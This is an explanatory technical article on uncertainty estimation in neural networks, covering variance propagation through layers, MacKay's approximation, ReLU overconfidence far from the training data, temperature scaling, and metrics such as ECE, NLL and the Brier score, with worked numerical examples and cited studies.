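# Uncertainty-aware deep learning: tracking the variance of activations for calibration and out-of-distribution detection

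## What it means for a network to carry uncertainty

Uncertainty-aware deep learning uses neural networks that estimate how reliable their own outputs are. An ordinary network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction by passing single numbers through a chain of layers. Those numbers don't show how loosely the training data determined them or how noisy the input was. One remedy is to treat the numbers inside the network as random quantities and pass a variance along with each. Engineers want these uncertainty estimates mainly to make a network's confidence match how often it is right and to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data.

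### Layers, logits and confidence

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The sum is the unit's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. A popular function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, depth would be pointless, because two stacked layers of weighted sums reduce to a single weighted sum of the original inputs, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) shows algebraically.

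In a classifier the last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits $a_1, \dots, a_n$ into

$$y_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{a_i}}.$$

Softmax turns logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" into 0.88 and 0.12. The outputs $y_j$ are positive and sum to 1, so one can read them as probabilities, and the largest is the network's confidence. But softmax gives any list of logits this form, so the network is not necessarily right 88% of the time when its confidence is 0.88.

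### One small layer, with and without variance

Suppose a layer receives two sensor readings, 3 and 2. Unit A adds the readings and subtracts 5. Unit B subtracts the second reading from the first. The pre-activations are 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves both unchanged.

Now let the sensors be noisy. The mean of a noisy quantity is its average over many repeats; its variance is the average squared distance from that mean, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation. Say the first reading has mean 3 and variance 4, the second has mean 2 and variance 1, and their errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution,

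$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ fix the whole curve, which makes them a natural pair of numbers to carry.

Variances of independent quantities add whether the quantities are added or subtracted, so both units' pre-activations have variance 5. Unit A's has mean 0 and unit B's has mean 1. The two pre-activations are correlated because they share the same sensors. A high reading from the first sensor raises both, while a high reading from the second raises A's and lowers B's. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is 4 − 1 = 3.

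Covariance matters when a later unit combines the two pre-activations. Their sum is twice the first reading minus 5, which has variance 16. Adding their individual variances, 5 and 5, gives only 10, and the missing 6 is twice their covariance. Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, state the general rule but then drop the covariances. They argue that this is plausible "at least on initialization" because random weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, but training doesn't guarantee that the weights stay that way.

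ReLU changes the means as well. Unit A's pre-activation is negative half the time, and ReLU replaces those values with zero while keeping the positive ones. The average activation is therefore about 0.89, whereas the ordinary network, given the average readings, computes 0. Shekhovtsov and colleagues show the same gap in a trained LeNet, a small image classifier. Its average output over many noisy copies of an image differed from its output for the clean image. They describe a standard network as one that propagates only the means, but these results suggest that the means it propagates are slightly wrong.

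Side by side, the two computations run like this, with each pair giving a mean and then a variance:

| Stage | Ordinary network | Network with mean-variance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 and 2 | (3, 4) and (2, 1) |
| Pre-activations of A and B | 0 and 1 | (0, 5) and (1, 5) |
| Activations after ReLU | 0 and 1 | (0.89, 1.70) and (1.48, 2.65) |
| Each later layer | one number per unit | one pair per unit |
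| Logits | one number per class | one pair per class |
| Softmax | probabilities from one set of logits | probabilities averaged over the spread of the logits |

Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, describe a chain of operators, each of which corresponds to one layer of the original network and maps a mean and a variance to a new mean and variance. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, also keep the covariances between units. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 variances but about half a million distinct covariances.

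### Where the spread comes from

In *Feed-forward Propagation in Probabilistic Neural Networks with Categorical and Max Layers*, Shekhovtsov and Flach list dropout, units that are random by design, and uncertain parameters as sources of uncertainty, in addition to sensor noise.

Many settings of the weights fit a finite training set about equally well, so one can represent this uncertainty by giving each weight a mean and a variance instead of a single value. If the weights are independent and the inputs are exact, each weight adds its own variance times the square of its input to the variance of the pre-activation. For example, if a unit has inputs of 3 and 2 and each weight has a variance of 0.1, the pre-activation has variance 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Doubling the inputs raises this to 5.2. The variance of the pre-activation therefore depends on the input, even though the variances of the weights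 are fixed after training.

Dropout injects noise by switching off units at random during training. If an activation of 3 drops to zero half the time and doubles otherwise, it has mean 3 and variance 9. At prediction time, the usual practice is to replace each noisy unit with its expected value, which removes the variance. Engineers can also put the randomness directly on the activations, as *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) does for networks whose weights stay frozen.

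### Two other variances with the same name

"Activation variance" can also mean two things unrelated to uncertainty about a prediction. Both can be read from a grid of pre-activations with a row for each training image and a column for each unit.

Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization*, rescales each column by that column's mean and variance. This is the spread of one unit over the dataset. Layer normalization, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, works along the rows and uses the spread across all the units of a layer for a single input. The variance that uncertainty-aware networks track belongs to one cell: fix the image and the unit, redraw the weights or the noise, and watch how far the number moves. For unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units, with pre-activation $a_i(x)$ on input $x$:

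$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{x}\,[a_i(x)]}_{\text{over the dataset}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\big(a_i(x)-\bar a(x)\big)^2}_{\text{across units}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{weights, noise}}\,[a_i(x)]}_{\text{one unit, one input}}$$

An ordinary network computes the same activation for a given unit and input every time, so the variance of that activation is zero, however much activations differ across units and inputs. Layer normalization's variance is easier than batch normalization's to confuse with the variance that an uncertainty-aware network tracks, because it also changes with the input. Batch normalization's statistics are fixed by prediction time.

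### Posterior, predictive distribution and two kinds of uncertainty

The Bayesian account of uncertain weights starts from a prior, a distribution over weight settings $\theta$ before any data. It then reweights each setting by how well that setting explains the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The result is the posterior, $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so in practice the word refers to an approximation, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. To predict an outcome $y$ for an input $x$, one averages the predictions of all the weight settings, each counted according to its posterior probability:

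$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

This average is the predictive distribution. Its integral is also intractable, and Wieczorek and colleagues describe the standard ways to approximate it. Monte Carlo sampling draws many sets of weights, runs the network once with each and averages the outputs. The mean network sets every weight to its posterior mean and runs once, which takes little compute but ignores the posterior's variance. Passing means and variances through the layers also takes a single run and keeps the variance, but it needs more compute than the mean network.

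Suppose only two weight settings remain, and they are equally plausible. For one blurred photograph, both give "cat" a probability of 0.5. For another photograph, the first setting gives nearly 1 and the second nearly 0. The predictive distribution averages the two settings, so it gives "cat" a probability of about 0.5 for both photographs. More training data could resolve the disagreement over the second photograph, but it would not remove the blur in the first.

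Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and remains however much data is collected, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model and can be reduced with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Uncertainty about whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, and uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" is epistemic. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

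Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty enter a Bayesian network at different places. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, separate the distribution of the network's output from the likelihood. Uncertain weights spread out the output distribution, which is epistemic uncertainty, while the likelihood models the aleatoric scatter of observations around that output. Activation variance contributes to the output distribution, but it isn't always epistemic. Variance that comes from sensor noise is normally aleatoric, and variance from dropout is epistemic only if dropout is interpreted as sampling from an approximate posterior.

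The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin toss as an example. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the "irreducible" uncertainty was ignorance of that state. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore call the split a modelling convention in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

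In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty through densities, information and variances, and have treated these distinct quantities as one. They propose starting from the decision at hand and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Variance is then the right measure when the loss is squared error, and entropy when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) takes up their diagnosis but offers a different decomposition, so the question remains open. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still usable as long as one holds the model and the available measurements fixed, but a claim that a method has measured "the" epistemic uncertainty of an input deserves more suspicion.

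### Output variance without activation variance

Estimating uncertainty does not require computing a variance for each unit. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starts. Suppose that for one input they predict 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10, and that each attaches a noise variance of 1 to its prediction. The variance of the five predictions, 0.4, estimates the epistemic part, the average noise variance estimates the aleatoric part, and the total is 1.4. This calculation uses no activation variances, which would be hard to define across the ensemble because unit 17 in one network has no particular counterpart in the next. Monte Carlo sampling also measures the spread of the final outputs. The main advantage of tracking variance layer by layer is that it needs only a single pass.

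Gillis and Trappenberg sort the field into families, to which one can add moment propagation, the layer-by-layer approach:

- Bayesian neural networks place a distribution over the weights and average predictions over it.
- Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on at prediction time and averages several runs.
- Deep ensembles average separately trained networks.
- Efficient ensemble approximations get several members out of one training run or one largely shared set of weights.
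- Last-layer and single-pass methods confine the uncertainty to the final layer, or derive it from how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data.
- Evidential networks output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities.
- Conformal prediction converts any model's scores into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, provided new cases resemble the ones used to set it up.
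- Post-hoc calibration rescales the confidences of a finished network using held-out data.
- Moment propagation computes the mean and variance of each layer's activations by formula.

The families overlap. Moment propagation in particular needs some other method to supply the uncertain weights or the noise.

### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns 80% confidence to each of a thousand predictions, about 800 of them should be correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of predictions, not of any single one. Calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

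An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. For a network trained on cats and dogs, a photograph of a truck is OOD, and under this broad definition so is an infrared image of a cat. *COOkeD* (2025) uses a narrower convention, common in image classification, that counts only new classes as OOD and excludes familiar classes with an altered appearance.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a good measure of uncertainty is not enough by itself to identify out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits, not whether the input came from outside the training distribution. A truck that shares enough features with the training dogs can be labeled "dog" with high confidence.

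## Why networks without variance are overconfident

An ordinary classifier computes its confidence from one set of logits, as if the training data had determined every weight exactly. This tends to make the confidence too high. The error can be modest for inputs that resemble the training data, but in a ReLU network confidence approaches certainty as inputs move far away from that data.

### Averaging over an uncertain logit

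With two classes, a network needs only one logit, which the sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, converts into the probability of the first class. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive logits give almost 1.

Suppose two equally plausible weight settings produce logits of 0 and 6 for "cat" on the same photograph. The probabilities are 0.5 and 0.998, so the predictive distribution gives "cat" their average, 0.75. Averaging the logits first gives 3, and $\sigma(3)$ is 0.95. The results differ because the sigmoid flattens near the top. Raising the logit from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05 to the probability, while lowering it from 3 to 0 subtracts 0.45. ReLU created the same kind of gap in the two-sensor example.

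Usually a logit has a continuous spread. If it is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of its sigmoid has no exact formula. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, proposed a simple approximation, which he described as a "moderation" of the classifier's outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

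The derivation replaces the sigmoid with another S-shaped curve, $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a Gaussian variable $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $x$. The curve $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ has the same slope as $\sigma(a)$ at zero, stays close to it elsewhere, and is much easier to average. For any constant $\lambda$, $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is the probability that $\lambda a - z$ is positive. When $a$ is also Gaussian, with mean $m$ and variance $v$, this difference is Gaussian with mean $\lambda m$ and variance $1+\lambda^2 v$, so the average of $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is exactly $\Phi(\lambda m/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 v})$. Setting $\lambda^2 = \pi/8$ and switching back to the sigmoid gives MacKay's formula.

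A logit with mean 3 and no variance gives a probability of 0.95. With a variance of 9, the approximation divides the logit by √(1 + 9π/8) ≈ 2.13, which shrinks it to 1.41 and lowers the probability to 0.80. Numerical integration gives 0.806, so the approximation loses very little accuracy here.

The formula divides the mean by a positive number, so it never moves a prediction across 0.5. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) point out in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that adding variance to a trained two-class network in this way therefore doesn't change its predicted classes. With more classes, the usual extension divides each logit by its own factor before the softmax, so the predicted class can change if the variances differ. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025) use the approximation in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* to get class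 probabilities from a single pass.

### ReLU classifiers far from the data

The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 is moderate, but the gap can become much wider far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

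The proof uses the fact that a ReLU unit is either off, outputting zero, or on, passing its input through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every logit is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, and each one holds in a single flat-sided region of the input space.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one of them never comes back to it. After finitely many crossings the ray must enter a region where it stays for good. There, the logit of class $k$ is

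$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where the slopes $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The lead of the top class over each rival grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing lead into near certainty. If there are two classes, the lead is 3 at some point in this region and the constants are negligible, then the lead is 30 at ten times the distance. Confidence there falls short of 1 by about one part in ten trillion.

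The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, a condition that a normally trained network would almost never violate. It does not show that the confident prediction is sensible. The direction of the ray determines the predicted class, and the training data may contain nothing along that direction.

Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). Real pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, confidence still exceeded 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

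The network is also overconfident on real photographs from another source, though less severely. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs from CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. Spreading its probability evenly over the ten classes would give a confidence of 0.10.

Training on noise can postpone overconfidence to larger inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probabilities to noise images, including versions altered to make the network as confident as possible. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on ordinary noise fell to 10%, but scaling the noise by a median factor of 45 still raised confidence to 99.9%. They concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem. Networks built from radial basis functions approach equal probabilities far from the training points, because their features fade with distance.

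### A Gaussian over the last layer

The proof by Hein and colleagues assumes that each weight has one fixed value. Kristiadi and colleagues dropped that assumption for the last layer only, giving its weights a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They obtained the Gaussian with the Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain the trained weights are from the curvature of the training loss around them.

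Let $\phi$ be the list of activations that enters the last layer. The logit has mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, so its mean scales with the activations and its variance with their square, as in the earlier example with uncertain weights. Far out along a ray, the activations grow in proportion to the distance $\delta$, so the mean logit grows with $\delta$ and its variance with $\delta^2$.

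Suppose the mean is $3\delta$ and the variance $9\delta^2$, which matches the earlier example at $\delta = 1$. MacKay's formula gives

$$\frac{3\delta}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,9\delta^2}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{3}{3\sqrt{\pi/8}} \approx 1.60 \qquad (\delta\to\infty),$$

because the 1 under the root becomes negligible and $\delta$ cancels. The sigmoid of 1.60 is 0.83. An ordinary network, which has the same mean logit but no variance, goes to 1.

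Confidence in this example rises with distance, from 0.80 at $\delta=1$ to 0.83. The variance keeps it away from 1 but doesn't bring it back to 0.5, because far out on the ray each weight setting gives a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1. The average is then roughly the share of weight settings that give "cat" the higher probability, and this share doesn't change with distance. About 84% of a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 3 lies above zero, so the exact limit is 0.84, close to the formula's 0.83.

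For the general case with two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove the bound

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\text{confidence} \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the length of the mean weight vector and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the weights in the direction that the training data determine best. With a length of 3 and a smallest variance of 9, the bound is again 0.83. If the smallest variance is 0.09, the bound rises to 0.9999999, which is true but useless as a safeguard. How much protection the theorem offers thus depends on how much variance the posterior retains.

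The researchers took the two CIFAR-10 classes that were hardest to distinguish and tested the classifier on noise images scaled by 100. The ordinary network's average confidence on the noise was 98.9%, higher than on real photographs. The last-layer Gaussian reduced this to 50.6%, but it also reduced average confidence on familiar photographs from 96.3% to 76.4%. The researchers had chosen the width of the prior partly by rewarding low confidence on noise, so the test was quite close to what they had tuned for.

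The proof covers only two classes, and the experiments with ten classes were less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered confidence to 17% for CIFAR-10 but left it at 99.9% for MNIST. A more elaborate Gaussian over all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 56%. The main attraction of the last-layer method was its speed. It took 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and about 150 for the more elaborate Gaussian.

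### Variance that grows with the cube of distance

Confidence returns to 0.5 only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. A finite ReLU network can't achieve this, because no more units switch on once a ray has entered its final region. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a random function made of infinitely many ReLU features with regularly spaced switching points, so the input keeps passing new ones however far it moves.

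The added function has mean zero, so it does not change the mean logit. Its variance is negligible near the training data and grows as $\delta^3$ farther out. The mean logit still grows as $\delta$, but the square root in MacKay's formula now grows as $\delta^{1.5}$. The mean divided by the square root therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, and confidence falls toward 0.5 for two classes, or $1/C$ for $C$ classes. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this for any number of classes if one approximates the network as linear in its weights and uses the extended MacKay formula.

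Adding a variance of $\delta^3$ to the running example gives the last column below. All the confidences come from MacKay's formula.

| Distance $\delta$ | Variance 0 | Variance $9\delta^2$ | Variance $9\delta^2+\delta^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | almost 1 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The decline is slow, and most unfamiliar inputs in practice are not 10,000 times as far out as the training data. To make the method react sooner, the researchers also applied the extra variance to the network's internal activations, where an unusual image may be farther from the training data than it is in pixel values. They then tested how well the method detected images from other datasets at a true-positive rate of 95%. For MNIST, the false-positive rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, it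 barely moved, from 29.8% to 29.6%, so correct behavior at infinity evidently guarantees little about images from a similar dataset. Using noise images to set the size of the extra variance lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2% but made calibration on familiar data slightly worse.

### Overconfidence on familiar data

Networks can also be overconfident on inputs from the same source as their training data, for reasons that have little to do with distance from that data. The classic demonstration, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), compared the small LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

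Guo and colleagues found that greater depth, greater width, batch normalization and a weaker penalty on large weights were all associated with worse calibration. They didn't claim to have established causes, but they offered a plausible mechanism. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which penalizes a network for giving low probability to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for the same images got worse, as measured by NLL.

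Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k\ \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_k .$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. With $T=2$, for example, a two-class logit of 3 becomes 1.5 and the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.82. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Minimizing the NLL on held-out data gives the value of $T$ and takes a fraction of a second.

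For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, this reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix to the logits, raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out data. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration was nearly one-dimensional, meaning the logits were too large overall. But they assumed the held-out data and the test data came from the same distribution.

### How calibrated current models are

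The overconfidence found in 2017 no longer holds for every image classifier. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent architectures, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All three were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, whereas an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. These networks also omit weight variance, so that omission doesn't by itself determine whether average confidence is too high or too low, and training choices can outweigh its effect.

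The networks' behavior under changed conditions fits the argument about variance better. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, for instance with noise, confidence rose relative to accuracy in every architecture. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer ones started out underconfident, so the same change made most of them better calibrated. Their good calibration on corrupted images is unreliable because it came from two errors that partly canceled.

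Temperature scaling then undid the cancellation. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but increased EVA's ECE by 0.034 on the most severe of five levels of corruption. Correcting an underconfident network requires a temperature below 1, which makes the network overconfident on images for which its original confidence was about right.

Most of the evidence on language models concerns confidence percentages generated as text rather than internal probabilities. Companies often don't disclose those probabilities, so researchers prompt the model for a percentage along with its answer. This percentage is the confidence estimate that most users can get, but the argument about averaging a sigmoid doesn't directly predict it.

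ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% earns 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Some of the best models were underconfident, especially on questions whose answers they could not have known, where they stated 25% but guessed right more often than that.

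Calibration also varies with the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026), most models from June 2026 were overconfident. The worst averaged 87.5% confidence and 58.3% accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a month later, was calibrated to within 0.1 percentage points. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested a model from the same family, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of them. The sample included only conjectures with estimates of at least 50%, so it can't show whether lower estimates are accurate. But a calibrated model would have settled most of these conjectures.

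How a language model learns probably matters too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues, who found that training a model to imitate text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while optimizing it for rewards leads to overconfidence. In the paper's own task, stated confidence did not help identify the correct answers for five of six models. Current models are therefore not all overconfident, and missing variance does not explain every case in which they are.

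### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling and MacKay's formula both divide a logit by a number. The difference is that MacKay's number depends on the input:

$$T(x) = \sqrt{1+\frac{\pi\,v(x)}{8}}.$$

Suppose one photograph has a mean logit of 3 and a variance of 9, perhaps because little in the training data resembles it, and another has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. If the variance is ignored, the first gets a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.88. MacKay's formula divides the first logit by 2.13 and the second by 1.09, which gives 0.80 and 0.86 and reverses the order. Scaling both logits by a single temperature cannot reverse the order, since $3/T$ is larger than $2/T$ for every positive $T$.

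The same limitation appears along a ray. If the top class's lead grows as $3\delta$, dividing it by a fixed temperature $T$ gives $3\delta/T$, which still grows without limit. Fitting $T$ to familiar data changes only how quickly confidence approaches 1. In the two-class CIFAR-10 test by Kristiadi and colleagues, temperature scaling lowered the average confidence on distant noise only from 98.9% to 97.6%. A much higher temperature would have lowered it further but also made the network needlessly unsure about ordinary photographs.

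The order of the confidences matters when a system answers only the questions it is most confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Wieczorek and colleagues compared temperature scaling with averaging over uncertain weights in this setting. On CIFAR-100, the mean network could answer 39.2% of the test images with at most 0.5% of its answers wrong. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 4.6% to 2.8%, but the share of images it could answer was no higher, at 37.4%. Averaging the predictions of four randomly drawn sets of weights raised the share to 44.9%. But with a much smaller network on CIFAR-10, the same averaging gave 16.1%, slightly less than the mean network's 16.8%.

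## How to measure calibration, abstention and detection

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the network's calibration error but did not let it safely classify more images. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the network is for. A weather service needs probabilities that match how often events occur. A clinic that passes doubtful scans to a doctor needs wrong answers to have the lowest confidence, regardless of the exact values. A system that flags unfamiliar inputs needs to score them higher than familiar ones. The tests are best chosen before the method, because most methods look good on at least one of them.

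### Calibration error and its bins

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts $n$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

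If 30 of the 40 predictions at 0.6 are right instead, the gaps become 0.1 and 0.15, and the ECE rises to 0.12. But if one wide bin holds the same 100 predictions, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.78, so the ECE is zero because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other.

Narrow bins prevent this but hold fewer predictions, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, even in a perfectly calibrated network. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this trade-off and cites evidence that bins with equal numbers of predictions are less biased than bins of equal width. The choice of bins matters most when confidences cluster. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where most of its stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about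 13% of its value, so a difference of that size between two methods may come from the bins.

No binning method fully removes the difficulty. A network with continuous outputs almost never gives the same probability twice, so one can't observe how often the event happens at exactly that probability and has to assume that nearby probabilities behave alike. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the limit for a squared version of ECE with two classes. If the network's outputs cover a range around 0.5, then for any estimator and any amount of data there are distributions on which the estimator's average is wrong by essentially 0.125 or more. On the same scale, predicting 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.8 gives an error of only 0.01.

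They propose a measure without bins, rankECE. One sorts the predictions by probability $p_i$, subtracts each probability from its outcome $y_i$ (1 or 0), and multiplies neighboring results:

$$\mathrm{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-p_i)(y_{i+1}-p_{i+1}).$$

Neighboring predictions have nearly the same probability, but the random noise in their outcomes is independent. Averaging the product removes this noise and leaves the square of their shared calibration error, which is 0.01 for a predicted probability of 0.9 and an actual frequency of 0.8. On average, rankECE never overstates the squared calibration error, but it can greatly understate it if the error varies sharply between neighboring probabilities.

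### Scores for whole probabilities

A forecaster who always states the base rate, the average chance of rain, is calibrated but uninformative. If it rains on 24 of 80 days, this forecaster says 30% every day. Another forecaster says 10% on 60 days, 6 of which are rainy, and 90% on the other 20, 18 of which are rainy. Both forecasters have an ECE of zero.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score do separate the two. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for input $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct class,

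$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac1n\sum_{i}\ln p_{i,y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \big(p_{ik}-\mathbb{1}[k=y_i]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k=y_i]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The constant forecast has an NLL of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.42, while the more informative forecast has 0.33 and 0.18. (With two classes, this Brier score is twice the squared error of a single probability, the version that ConfidenceBench uses.)

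Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) explains that the Brier score splits into a term for calibration and a term for sharpness, the information in the forecast. Here the calibration term is zero for both forecasters, so their scores differ only in sharpness.

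NLL and the Brier score differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.001, that prediction adds 6.9 to the NLL before averaging. The NLL penalty has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty for a single prediction never exceeds 2.

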